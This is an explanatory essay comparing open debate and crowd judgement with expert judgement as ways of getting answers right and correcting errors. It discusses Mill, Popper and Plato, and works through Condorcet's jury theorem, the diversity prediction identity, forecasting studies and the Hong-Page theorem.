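# Open debate and crowds against expert judgement: which corrects errors better

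## What is being compared, and how accuracy is scored

People have disagreed since antiquity about how a society should find out what is true. One side favours the open competition of ideas, in which anyone may propose, attack or defend a claim and no body has the power to settle a question by authority alone. The other would leave hard questions to expert judgement, the verdict of one person or a small group whom others trust for credentials, specialist knowledge or a reputation for good reasoning. The disagreement continues, for instance between the economist Glen Weyl and the blogger Scott Alexander over technocracy. Over the past century or so, statisticians, psychologists and forecasters have also studied the question empirically by giving crowds and experts the same problems and counting the errors.

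Much of the older argument comes from political philosophy, where the question of who judges best is closely tied to that of who should govern. In that field, epistemic democracy is the view that democratic procedures are valuable partly because they tend to reach correct decisions. Epistocracy is rule by the knowledgeable, for example by giving more votes to people who pass a test.

### The case for open competition

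The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of open debate in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that anyone who silences an opinion may be silencing a true one, and that to rule this out is to claim infallibility. An opinion that is mostly false may still contain some truth that the prevailing view lacks. And a wholly true opinion that nobody contests becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth", because people keep repeating it but forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means.

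Mill argued that we can reasonably presume an opinion true when its opponents have had every chance to refute it and have failed, but that we should not presume it true in order to stop them trying. This was his reply to the objection that governments already levy taxes and wage wars on judgements that may be wrong, so they may also ban doctrines they firmly believe to be harmful. He thought even Newton's physics would deserve less trust if the law forbade people to question it.

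Mill wrote that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge at all, and the hundredth is only better by comparison. He thought human judgement was worth relying on because discussion and experience can correct it. He did not believe that truth wins by its own strength. By his count, persecutors had put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther, and he thought the one real advantage of a true opinion was that later generations tend to rediscover it. He granted that free debate often makes partisans more extreme, but said it benefits the calmer bystander who listens to both sides.

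The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes supplied the market metaphor that most people now use. In 1919, in *Abrams v. United States*, the US Supreme Court upheld twenty-year prison sentences for a group of Russian immigrants who had circulated leaflets against the dispatch of American troops after the Russian Revolution. Holmes dissented, and the National Constitution Center excerpts his opinion on its page about the case. He thought the leaflets silly and the creed behind them ignorant, but he defended them because he believed that society reaches the good it wants more surely through "free trade in ideas", and that the best test of a thought is its power to "get itself accepted in the competition of the market". This is a riskier claim than Mill's, because if acceptance is the test, it is hard to say what has gone wrong when a false idea is widely accepted. Holmes himself called the theory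 an experiment, and he allowed the state to act against speech that threatened immediate harm.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper asked how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He complained that Plato had misled political thought by asking "Who should rule?", since that question invites answers such as "the wisest" or "the people" and nobody can guarantee the wisdom of either. Popper divided governments into democracies, which the ruled can remove without bloodshed, and those they can remove only by revolution. He did not promise that democracies would choose better policies, or even be wiser than a benevolent tyrant. In *On the Theory of Democracy*, a 1987 article for *Der Spiegel*, he added that rulers whom voters can throw out have a strong reason to keep people content, and that a party that loses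 badly has to examine its mistakes.

Popper applied the same reasoning to knowledge. In a lecture on the sources of knowledge and ignorance, he argued that there are many sources of knowledge and that none has final authority. He conceded that a physics journal carries more weight on a problem in physics than a newspaper does, but said that it too can be wrong. So instead of asking which source is most reliable, he asked, "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" He answered that people do it by criticising one another's guesses and, if they can, their own.

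### The case for the knowledgeable few

Plato made the opposing case in *The Republic*, where Socrates declares that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers are kings or kings become philosophers. Plato argues through a parable about a ship whose captain is bigger and stronger than the crew but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much of a navigator. The sailors quarrel over the helm, and each claims a right to steer although none has learned how. The mutineers refuse to listen to the true pilot and dismiss him as "a prater, a star-gazer, a good-for-nothing".

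The parable makes a strong case that skill exists and that a vote does not confer it. It is weaker on how anyone recognises the skilled pilot. Sailors can see whether a ship reaches port, but a ruler's wisdom is usually harder to judge. Popper argued that a state that wants the best to rule needs an institution to pick them out in advance, and he thought no institution could do this. Mill's favourite example, the emperor Marcus Aurelius, supports the same point. Mill considered him the wisest and gentlest ruler of his age, yet he persecuted Christianity from a sense of duty.

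The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that voters are hampered less by stupidity than by their distance from events, because citizens of a modern state have to judge things they never see. He thought legislators were no better placed, and called a congress "a group of blind men in a vast, unknown world". In his view, pooling what each district knows does not help much, because the effects of most laws are hidden from every district. A factory head learns how efficient the works are from the accounts, not from chatting to the foreman. Lippmann concluded that common interests "can be managed only by a specialized class". He did not suppose that this class would be trustworthy by nature. It acts on information the public lacks, and the public can call it to account only after the fact. His remedy was to record what officials do and measure the results. He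 valued free speech highly but thought it could not do the technical and expensive work of gathering facts.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American political philosopher Jason Brennan argued for some form of epistocracy, such as requiring voters to pass an exam, or giving everyone one vote and extra votes to those who do well on an exam. He divided citizens into three types. "Hobbits", like the typical American non-voter, care little about politics and know little about it. "Hooligans", who include most regular voters and most politicians, follow politics the way rabid fans follow a team. They can argue for their own side but cannot fairly describe the other, and they seek out news that agrees with them. "Vulcans" base their opinions on evidence and can explain an opposing view to the satisfaction of those who hold it, though Brennan admitted that nobody is a perfect vulcan. He argued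 that ignorance is a sensible response to incentives, because one voter among some 210 million has almost no chance of changing a result and so gains almost nothing from studying policy. He did not expect public discussion to solve the problem, because hooligans use it to defend their side and mislead one another.

The argument has two gaps that matter for the evidence. It assumes that people who know more are also more just and less biased, which Valerie Soon disputed in a review of the book. And even many surveys showing that voters are ignorant would not establish whether those who pass the exam would, as a group, decide better than everybody together. The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks they would not, because a large and varied group can reason better than a smaller group of abler people.

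### Four opponents for a crowd

"Crowds beat experts" can mean several things, and the same numbers can support some of them and refute others. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 beans and four visitors guess 700, 980, 1,200 and 1,500. Their average is 1,095, which is 95 too many. That is much closer than their individual guesses, which miss by 255 on average, but not as close as the best guess, which misses by 20. It is also further off than the guess of a single professional packer, who says 1,050. If three more packers guess 920, 1,090 and 980, the four packers' average is 1,010, only 10 too many, so the crowd also does much worse than an equally large group of experts.

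Arithmetic ensures that a crowd's average is never further from the truth than its members are on average, so beating the average member shows little. Beating the best member is hard, but that comparison can mislead because "best" often means best in hindsight. In a big enough crowd, someone will come close by luck, and nobody could have known beforehand whom to ask. Comparing a thousand amateurs with one expert mixes the effect of knowledge with the effect of numbers. Only a comparison between groups of equal size separates the two.

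The confusion is at least as old as Aristotle, who compared the judgement of the many to a feast with many contributors, which is better than a dinner one person pays for. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has pointed out that this comparison may be an argument only against rule by one man, since a small aristocracy could also hold a shared feast.

A second distinction is between aggregation and deliberation. In aggregation, somebody combines separate judgements by a rule such as majority vote, mean or median, and the judges need not speak to each other. In deliberation, they exchange reasons and evidence before the group judges. The success or failure of one method is not evidence for or against the other. For example, an accurate average of private guesses does not support Mill and Popper's case for criticism, which is a form of deliberation.

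### Being right now and getting it right later

Error correction is the replacement of a false belief held by an institution with a true one. It is measured by whether it happens and how long it takes. A body can be accurate but bad at correcting its errors. For example, a panel might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and never reopen any of them, while a looser body starts with only 75 right but finds and fixes a fifth of its remaining errors every year. After four years the looser body would have slightly more errors than the panel's ten, and after five it would have about eight. Whether the looser body is better overall depends on how much harm its early errors do and whether anyone can undo it.

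Popper's case for open debate rests almost entirely on correcting errors. It would be refuted by evidence that open societies are no quicker than closed ones to drop their mistakes, but not by crowds repeatedly losing accuracy contests. Lippmann thought the truest opinion probably does win "if you allow the competition to extend over a sufficiently long time", but that is little help to an official who must decide this week.

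### Facts and values

All these comparisons assume that a question has a right answer, but many political questions do not have one in any simple sense. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (first published in 1942), denied that there is a single common good on which rational argument could bring everyone to agree, because ultimate values lie "beyond the range of mere logic". Knowing how to reach a port gives Plato's pilot no special standing on which port the passengers should want.

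Most real decisions involve questions of both fact and value. How many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate is a question of fact, though a hard one, and specialists may be better at answering it. How to weigh those jobs against higher pay for everyone else is a question of value. The American philosopher David Estlund still thinks that people expect a vote to track something beyond their preferences. He argues that if fairness were all that mattered, they should be just as happy to settle an election by tossing a coin.

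### The Brier score

For factual questions whose answers will become known later, the usual measure is the Brier score. A forecaster states a probability, and the score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

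Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. Suppose eight out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives each event an 80% chance scores 0.16 on average. Exaggerating to 100% would give a worse score of 0.20, and so would a timid 60%.

Published scores can't always be compared directly, because some studies use the version that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, which runs from 0 to 2. It adds the squared gap for "will not happen" to the squared gap for "will happen", which doubles every score on yes-or-no questions. The scores in the 80% example become 0.08 and 1.28, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Where it rains on one day in fifty, anyone who says 2% every morning will score about 0.02 without any skill, while the best possible forecaster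 of fair coin tosses will score 0.25.

### What a fair test needs

The crowd and the experts must answer the same questions at the same time, since a crowd that answers a week later has a week's more news. It also matters whether the crowd could read the experts' views first. If it could, a win shows that a crowd can improve on expert opinion, but not how well it would have done without it.

Each question needs a known answer that comes from neither group, because amateurs graded by their agreement with specialists can never outscore the specialists.

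A fair comparison needs a rule for choosing cases that is set before anyone looks at the results. Many lone dissenters turned out to be right, but far fewer people remember the ones who were wrong. Lippmann noticed this habit among supporters of free debate, who tend to think of "heretics persecuted when they lived, canonized after they were dead". Critics of democracy can be just as selective by citing foolish referendums, and a list of expert blunders means little without a count of the times experts were right.

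Finally, the experts must have been trying to be accurate. A commentator who wants to be invited back on television, an official who wants to prevent a panic, or a professor filling in an unpaid survey in two minutes may say things they would not bet on. Beating them tells us about the reliability of experts' public statements, which can matter a good deal to people who rely on them, but it is poor evidence about what the experts know.

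## Voting and averaging: when many judges beat one

A theorem about majority votes and an identity about averages explain most of what happens when people pool their judgements without discussing them. Both are short enough to check by hand, and they show when having many judges can make up for a lack of knowledge.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785, in a book that the minister Turgot had asked him to write. The French mathematician Poisson wrote in 1835 that Condorcet was the first to try to calculate how likely a majority is to be right.

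The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, only one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so that one person's mistake gives no information about another's. It follows that a majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and that its chance of being right approaches 100%. For n voters the chance is

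P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

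If each voter is independently right with probability p, and p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right result. Adding two voters can change the majority result only if one vote separated the two sides, so we can treat one of the original voters as having cast the deciding vote. The new voters correct a wrong result if that voter was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a right result with probability p(1 − p)², which is smaller when p is above one half.

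Seventeen voters who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority 80% of the time, matching one expert who is right 80% of the time. But five such experts voting together have a correct majority 94% of the time, and it takes about sixty of the ordinary voters to match them. A large electorate has enough people to make up for lower individual accuracy in this way, but a committee is usually too small.

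The theorem also works in reverse. If 1,001 voters are each right 49% of the time, their majority is right only about 26% of the time, compared with about 74% if each is right 51% of the time. A big vote can therefore be much better or much worse than its members, depending on whether they are right more or less than half the time, and on a disputed question nobody can be sure of that beforehand.

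Larger groups can also do worse if the newcomers know less. If a hundred voters who are right 51% of the time join the five experts, the majority's accuracy drops from 94% to about 69%, because the newcomers' nearly random votes outweigh the experts' informed ones. The group would need nearly 6,000 such newcomers to get back to 94%. This is the best mathematical argument for epistocracy, but it depends on picking out the able in advance, which is the problem Popper raised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of people without a university degree, who might be as competent as those with one, in which case excluding them might make the group less accurate.

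### Shared errors

Condorcet's least plausible assumption is that voters' errors are independent. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but they can still make the same errors because they may have heard the same witness, read the same newspaper or learned the same method.

Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time in ordinary cases, but in one case in five a misleading source, such as a convincing liar, lowers this to 40%. Overall, each voter is right 56% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of 1,001 voters would almost never be wrong. But in the misleading cases each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. The majority is right in nearly all the ordinary cases and nearly none of the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many people vote.

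Chance that the majority is right:

| Voters | Each right 60%, independent | Each right 49%, independent | Each right 60%, but 40% in one case in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% | 56% |
| 17 | 80% | 47% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 42% | 79% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 26% | 80% |

An expert who sees through the liar often enough to be right 85% of the time would beat a crowd of any size. But expert panels have the same problem when their members share a source. If every specialist in a field trusts one flawed study, asking a hundred of them is hardly safer than asking ten.

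Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, built shared error into the Condorcet jury theorem. They treat votes as independent only after fixing everything the voters have in common, such as the evidence and the witnesses. That makes independence believable, but the assumption that voters are more often right than wrong becomes harder to defend, because it would have to hold in all circumstances, even when a witness lies. They therefore assume only a "tendency to competence", which lets voters do badly in some circumstances as long as those where they do correspondingly well are at least as common. For example, cases where each voter has a 60% chance of being right must be at least as common as cases where each has a 40% chance.

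Under these assumptions, larger groups do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. The limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. If the evidence misleads people in one case in ten and is useless in another one in ten, the limit is 80% + 5% = 85%. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Their comparison is between groups of equally competent people, so it doesn't show whether a crowd beats a panel of experts.

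In Condorcet's version of the jury theorem, education and discussion hardly matter, because enough voters who are each right 51% of the time will do as well as a few who are right 90% of the time. In the later version, adding voters soon stops helping. To raise the group's maximum accuracy, supporters of crowds should want the available evidence to mislead people less often. Discussion can help by spreading good evidence, but it can also spread mistakes. Experiments on social influence have measured the result in real groups.

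### Why an average beats its average member

For numerical guesses, an identity takes the place of the theorem. Call the truth T, each person's guess xᵢ and the mean of the guesses m. Each person's error splits into a distance from the crowd and the crowd's own error:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − T)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − T) + (m − T)².

Now average this over everyone. The middle term disappears, because distances above and below a mean always cancel. What remains, after rearranging, is

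(crowd's error)² = average squared individual error − variance of the guesses,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 130. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 900, which average 466.7. The mean guess is 106.7, and the guesses' variance around it is 422.2. The crowd's squared error is therefore 466.7 − 422.2 ≈ 44.4. Its square root is 6.7, the distance between 106.7 and 100.

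A variance can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members. The identity holds for any guesses, however ignorant or biased the people are, so it guarantees little. In particular, it doesn't show whether the crowd will beat its best member. In the example the crowd happens to beat everyone, since the best guess misses by 10. But if the middle person had guessed 102, the mean would be 104, and that person would beat the crowd.

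Researchers often call it the diversity prediction theorem, after the American social scientist Scott Page. Despite the name, more varied guesses don't necessarily make a crowd more accurate. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, point out that a change in the variance usually changes the individual errors as well. If the third person guesses 160 instead of 130, the variance rises from 422 to 1,089, but the average squared error rises from 467 to 1,367, so the crowd misses by 16.7 instead of 6.7.

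Averaging helps when guesses fall on both sides of the truth. If the true value is 100, guesses of 90 and 120 average 105, which is closer than either guess. Guesses of 110 and 120 average 115, which misses by 15, the average of the two individual misses.

A bias that everyone shares is the numerical counterpart of the lying witness. Suppose every guess leans 5 too high and also varies independently by about 20. One person's typical error, measured as the square root of the expected squared error, is then 20.6. Averaging sixteen people's guesses cuts it to 7.1, because the independent variation shrinks. Averaging ten thousand cuts it only to 5.0, because the shared bias of 5 remains however many people join.

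### Galton's ox and the professional forecasters

The standard example of a wise crowd is a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a livestock show in Plymouth. The English statistician Francis Galton reported the results in *Nature* in 1907. According to Dietrich and List's *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), about 800 people entered, and the median (middle) guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.75% above the true weight of 1,198 pounds. The mean was almost exactly right.

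Galton preferred the median because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. If a few visitors had guessed a million pounds, the mean would have been far too high, but the median would have barely changed. The median is also always at least as close to the truth as half the guesses, which isn't guaranteed for the mean. If the truth lies above the median, every guess below the median is further off, and if the truth lies below it, every guess above it is further off.

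Galton's crowd may not have been made up of amateurs. In a letter to *Nature* the same year, F. H. Perry-Coste objected that the entrants were probably mostly butchers and farmers, who judged the weight of animals for a living. If so, the contest shows that pooling many experts' estimates works well, not that amateurs outdo experts.

It was also only one contest. Nobre and Fontanari looked at three others, in which people guessed the number of sweets in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The mean guesses were off by 16.5%, 1.8% and 28.4%, and the winning guesses by 0.9%, 0.4% and 2%. People retell the cases where the crowd's average was accurate much more often than the cases where it wasn't.

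To avoid this kind of selection, Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, used every suitable contest in a large archive. The archive comes from a survey, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, that has asked professional economists each quarter since 1968 to predict figures such as unemployment and industrial output for that quarter and the next four. The researchers treated each figure and date as a separate contest, which gave 15,455 contests with about 35 entrants on average.

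The crowd's average error was about 20%, whether its estimate was the mean or the median. An economist picked at random was off by 22% on average, and the winner of each contest by 15%. A standard statistical method that extends past trends was off by 31%. The crowd was within 5% of the truth in 58% of contests, but it missed by more than 100% in about 3%, which raised its average error. The mean beat every participant in 1.5% of contests, and the median did in 2.6%. The mean beat most participants in only 67% of contests.

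*Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020), an earlier study of the same archive, includes a case that shows how weak the identity's guarantee is. In one forecast of the size of the US economy, 85% of the 39 economists were more accurate than the group's average forecast, because four wildly wrong forecasts skewed the average. The crowd still beat its "average member", but only because those four raised the average member's error so much. Across the study's forecasts, wider disagreement went with larger crowd errors.

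Reia and Fontanari also tested the popular explanation that individual errors cancel out. They replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose guesses varied just as much but centred on the truth. The simulated crowd beat most of its members in 99.8% of 8,650 contests and all of them in 16.3%. For the real economists, the figures were 66.8% and 1.7%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the economists tend to make the same errors. They don't see one another's forecasts, but they read the same statistics, and a shock that surprises one of them usually surprises the rest.

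Both studies conclude that crowds owe much of their fame to selective attention. That seems a fair account of their reputation, but too harsh on averaging as a method. Since nobody can pick the best forecaster beforehand, the realistic alternative is to choose one almost at random, who does worse than the average, and averaging needs nothing beyond the forecasts themselves. The gain in this archive is useful but modest, at about a tenth of the error. The archive includes only professionals, so it provides no evidence about amateurs.

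### Weighted votes and small skilled groups

A plain vote or average treats everyone alike, which wastes information if some judges are known to be better. For independent votes on a yes-or-no question, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule weights each vote in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that voter's chance of being right. Someone at 80% gets a weight of 1.39, someone at 60% gets 0.41 and someone at 50% gets 0. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side.

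If one expert is right 80% of the time and four other people are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority of the five is right 75% of the time, which is worse than asking the expert alone. Under the best weights, the four together weigh 1.62 and the expert weighs 1.39, so the four can overrule the expert only when they all agree. The group is then right 80.5% of the time, so the weights mostly prevent the loss from simple majority voting and barely improve on the expert.

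For numerical guesses, the average of a small skilled group can beat that of the whole crowd, but only when the difference in skill is large. Suppose that out of a hundred judges, five have a typical error of 10 and the others have a typical error of 50, with no shared bias. The five skilled judges' average has a typical error of 4.5, slightly better than the 4.9 for all hundred. If the other ninety-five have a typical error of 30 instead, the average of all hundred has a typical error of 2.9, much better than the five's 4.5. Weighting each judge's guess by the inverse of their squared typical error beats both averages, with a typical error of 3.4 when the others' error is 50 and 2.5 when it is 30.

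Shared bias strengthens the case for the small group. If the ninety-five scatter by 30 and also share a bias of 10 too high, the average of all hundred is typically off by about 10, while the average of the five is still typically off by 4.5 if they have no bias.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field's theory and practice, advises that following a single expert may work well when expertise varies widely within the crowd. A small group drawn from people above some minimum level of skill can be especially effective, because it keeps some variety while dropping the weakest judges.

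Weighting judges by skill depends on knowing who is skilled, and a short record is weak evidence of skill. If a hundred people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there are about two chances in three that at least one of them gets nine or more right. Giving that person a heavy weight would reward luck, and the plain average would do better. Weighting needs many scored questions of the same kind, which are possible to collect in weather or economics but rare for one-off political decisions.

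A judge who makes unusual mistakes can add more to a weighted average than a more accurate judge who repeats what everyone else says. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found signs of this in a crowd of fifteen AI language models that estimated probabilities for questions from a prediction market. Weighting the models' estimates, with weights learned from earlier questions, gave a better Brier score on 94 later questions than any single model or simple average. Models whose errors were less like the others' tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), while individual accuracy was almost uncorrelated with weight (−0.08). Fifteen models is a small sample for a correlation, but Douven cites a similar result in people, where groups whose members' judgements were less alike did better even after allowing for how accurate the members were.

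Averaging probabilities also tends to make forecasts too cautious. Suppose an event starts out as likely as not, and five people each hold a separate piece of evidence that justifies a 70% chance. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all five pieces could multiply the five odds of 7 to 3 together and reach about 99%. The average is right only if all five people are relying on the same evidence. So deciding how far to push a crowd's forecast towards certainty requires knowing how much evidence its members share.

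## Mathematical models of debate

Condorcet's theorem and the arithmetic of averages leave out deliberation, but economists and philosophers have built mathematical models that include it. Some describe a group that improves a solution step by step, and others describe a community of researchers who test rival theories and share their results.

### The Hong-Page theorem

The most cited of these models comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page, the social scientist behind the diversity prediction theorem. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they found that a team picked at random from a pool of capable problem solvers could beat a team of the best individuals, which they summarized as "diversity trumps ability". By diversity they meant differences in how people approach a problem, but readers have often applied the result to sex and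 ethnicity. According to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019), it has been cited in a brief to the US Supreme Court about the armed forces and in the case for a diversity requirement at UCLA.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A problem has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, of which d is the best. Each solver is a fixed rule that takes the current solution and either keeps it or replaces it with another.

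| Current solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average of 0.75 over the four starting points. Solvers in a group take turns until nobody can improve the solution. If all three start from a, Solver 1 moves to b and gets stuck, Solver 2 moves from b to c, and Solver 1 then moves from c to d. Together they reach d from every starting point, so their average is 1. A group of any number of copies of Solver 1 still averages 0.75, because they all get stuck in the same places.

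The example also illustrates the sound idea in the theorem, that people's scores when they work alone don't show what they would add to a team. Solvers 2 and 3 score the same, but Solver 1 always reaches d when paired with Solver 2 and does no better than alone when paired with Solver 3. The two weaker solvers together average 0.81, more than Solver 1 alone. (Romaniega mistakenly writes that a group without the best solver cannot beat it here, though it's true that such a group never gets from c to d.) In *Making the Difference*, Page presents the same idea as a reason for firms to hire people with different skills, since tools can do more together than separately.

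The general theorem needs stronger assumptions. Everyone must rank the possible solutions the same way, and nobody may ever replace a solution with a worse one. No solver may be perfect alone, but whenever the group has not reached the best solution, somebody in the pool must be able to improve on the current one. These assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool together always finds the best solution and agrees on it unanimously, while the best individual sometimes fails.

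The remaining steps concern how the two teams are chosen, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson explains with dice in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). If the pool has six solvers, one for each face of a die, fifty throws pick a "random" team that includes all six more than 99.9% of the time. The "best" team is the fifty best solvers that come up in 10,000 throws. The top solver comes up about 1,700 times, so copies of that solver fill all fifty places. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with its best member.

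Hong and Page said they were answering whether a firm with 1,000 applicants should hire the twenty with the highest scores or twenty at random, but their theorem treats the best performers as copies of one algorithm. The top twenty applicants would not be copies of one another, and even if they were, they could divide up the work. As Thompson says, ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do.

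Thompson also found an error in the original statement. If two solutions have the same value, one solver may swap the first for the second and another may swap it back, so the group never reaches the best answer. This is easily fixed by assuming that no two solutions tie. In a 2017 reply, Daniel Kuehn argued that her other objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result, and that she had misunderstood what social scientists use mathematics for. They often prove that a result holds under certain conditions without claiming that the conditions are common. This is a reasonable defence of theorems in general, and Condorcet's conclusion is also contained in his premises. But a real jury could come close to meeting Condorcet's premises, while this result assumes unlimited copies of each applicant, which no employer has.

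### When skill carries over

The better evidence for Hong and Page's claim is a computer simulation in the same paper, which does not need unlimited copies. Grim and colleagues repeated it. They placed 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random height from 1 to 100, with higher points representing better answers. Each solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 4, 12 and 5. The solver tries these steps in order, moves ahead whenever a step leads to a higher point, and stops when none of the three does. There are 1,320 possible solvers.

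A team of nine solvers takes turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Over 1,000 random rings, a team of the nine best individual solvers reached an average height of 92.53, and a team of nine random solvers reached 94.82. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers on any one ring tend to be alike. On one ring, all nine used the steps 4 and 12, so they mostly got stuck in the same places.

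Thompson reproduced the result but disputed the explanation. Computer scientists have long known that adding randomness can improve a search, and in her runs, the most diverse teams by Hong and Page's measure did worse than typical random teams. She noted that the measure counts disagreements between two lists of numbers, so it could equally be called hostility and used to argue that firms should hire people who dislike one another. Grim and colleagues found that the measure was at fault, because teams chosen to cover as many different step lengths as possible clearly beat the random ones. So variety helps in the simulation when it means having more methods to try.

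Grim and colleagues raised a more serious objection to the word "ability". Because the heights are random, a solver who does well on one ring is no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next, so the best solvers are only the luckiest. Someone who was right about this year's cars but had no better than an average chance of being right about next year's would hardly count as an expert.

They therefore made the rings smoother by choosing random heights for only some points and drawing straight lines between them. Nearby answers then have similar values, and certain steps work well on most rings, so skill carries over from one problem to another. For example, a step of 1 helps a solver climb any slope, and a step of 12 helps it jump across a valley. Once the random points were more than about four places apart on average, the team of best individuals did better than the random team.

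The best team's lead was small. When the random points were six places apart, it scored 0.760 and the random team 0.756, out of a maximum of 1. Random teams regained the lead on fairly smooth rings when solvers could have steps of up to 24, because there were more methods to cover. They also gained when all the members made proposals at once and the group adopted the best, instead of taking turns. Choosing the best individuals worked better for smaller teams, and variety worked better for larger ones. In many respects, teams that mixed the two did better than either.

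### Landemore's case for including everyone

Landemore bases an argument for democracy on Hong and Page's result. Nobody knows which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can tell which ways of thinking it will need. The easiest way to have them all, she argues, is to include everyone, and she calls this "numbers trump ability". In her model, citizens deliberate and then decide by majority vote. She therefore favours choosing representatives by lottery. She also uses the argument against Brennan's proposal to exclude ignorant voters. She expects deliberation to filter out bad arguments, so adding an uninformed person may slow the group down but won't make its answer worse.

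Romaniega objects that the theorem assumes this, through its rule that nobody ever makes a solution worse. The result depends heavily on that rule. Suppose a newcomer who moves the group from c back to b joins Solvers 1 and 2 in the four-solution example. If they speak in the order Solver 1, Solver 2, newcomer, a group that starts from a will go back and forth between b and c forever. Without the newcomer, it would have reached the best answer.

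Romaniega then proved an opposite theorem in the same framework. In it, a group with full variety, but with members who can sometimes block progress, does worse than a group with much less variety and no such members. He offers this as evidence that the conclusion depends on the modeller's assumptions, and does not think his theorem describes real societies either. He adds that if the members' abilities are uncertain, Landemore's own reasoning supports a minimum standard of competence, which is a form of epistocracy. Landemore has said that even if her argument fails to explain how actual democracies work, it can serve as an ideal to measure them against.

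In the conference paper *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) accept that one model is not enough to support a case for democracy. They collected 2,662 publications that cite Hong and Page's article or Page's book about it, and found about ten that either repeat the simulation or analyse the mathematics. In every simulation study, the diverse team won when the problem was as unpredictable as in the original. As problems became more predictable, the advantage shrank and then usually passed to the best individuals. Landemore and Sakai conclude that experts should lead where people know the probabilities, ordinary citizens where they don't, and mixed groups in the cases in between.

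This does favor the other side, but the evidence is weaker than the number of publications suggests. Five of the eight simulation studies use the same underlying program, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones. One of the eight, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022), concluded that the models "fail to provide reliable evidence of if and when" diversity beats ability.

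The step from the simulations to politics is weaker still. In the simulations, the diverse team wins on unpredictable problems because nobody's skill carries over, so there are no experts. Landemore and Sakai judged how predictable policy areas are with an index that counts how often newspapers mention uncertainty alongside each one. Health care scores 132 and monetary policy 96, so they would give citizens more say over health care and experts more say over interest rates. But newspapers may write about uncertainty in health care because politicians keep changing the rules, and that would not mean nobody is skilled at running a health system.

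### Questions with two answers

Many public decisions have only two options, such as whether to approve a drug or whether to convict. Weymark (2015), in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, showed that the Hong-Page theorem cannot apply to them. The theorem requires that somebody in the pool can move from the wrong answer to the right one, but also that nobody always gives the right answer. When there are only two options, anyone who can make that move always gives the right answer, so the two requirements cannot both be met.

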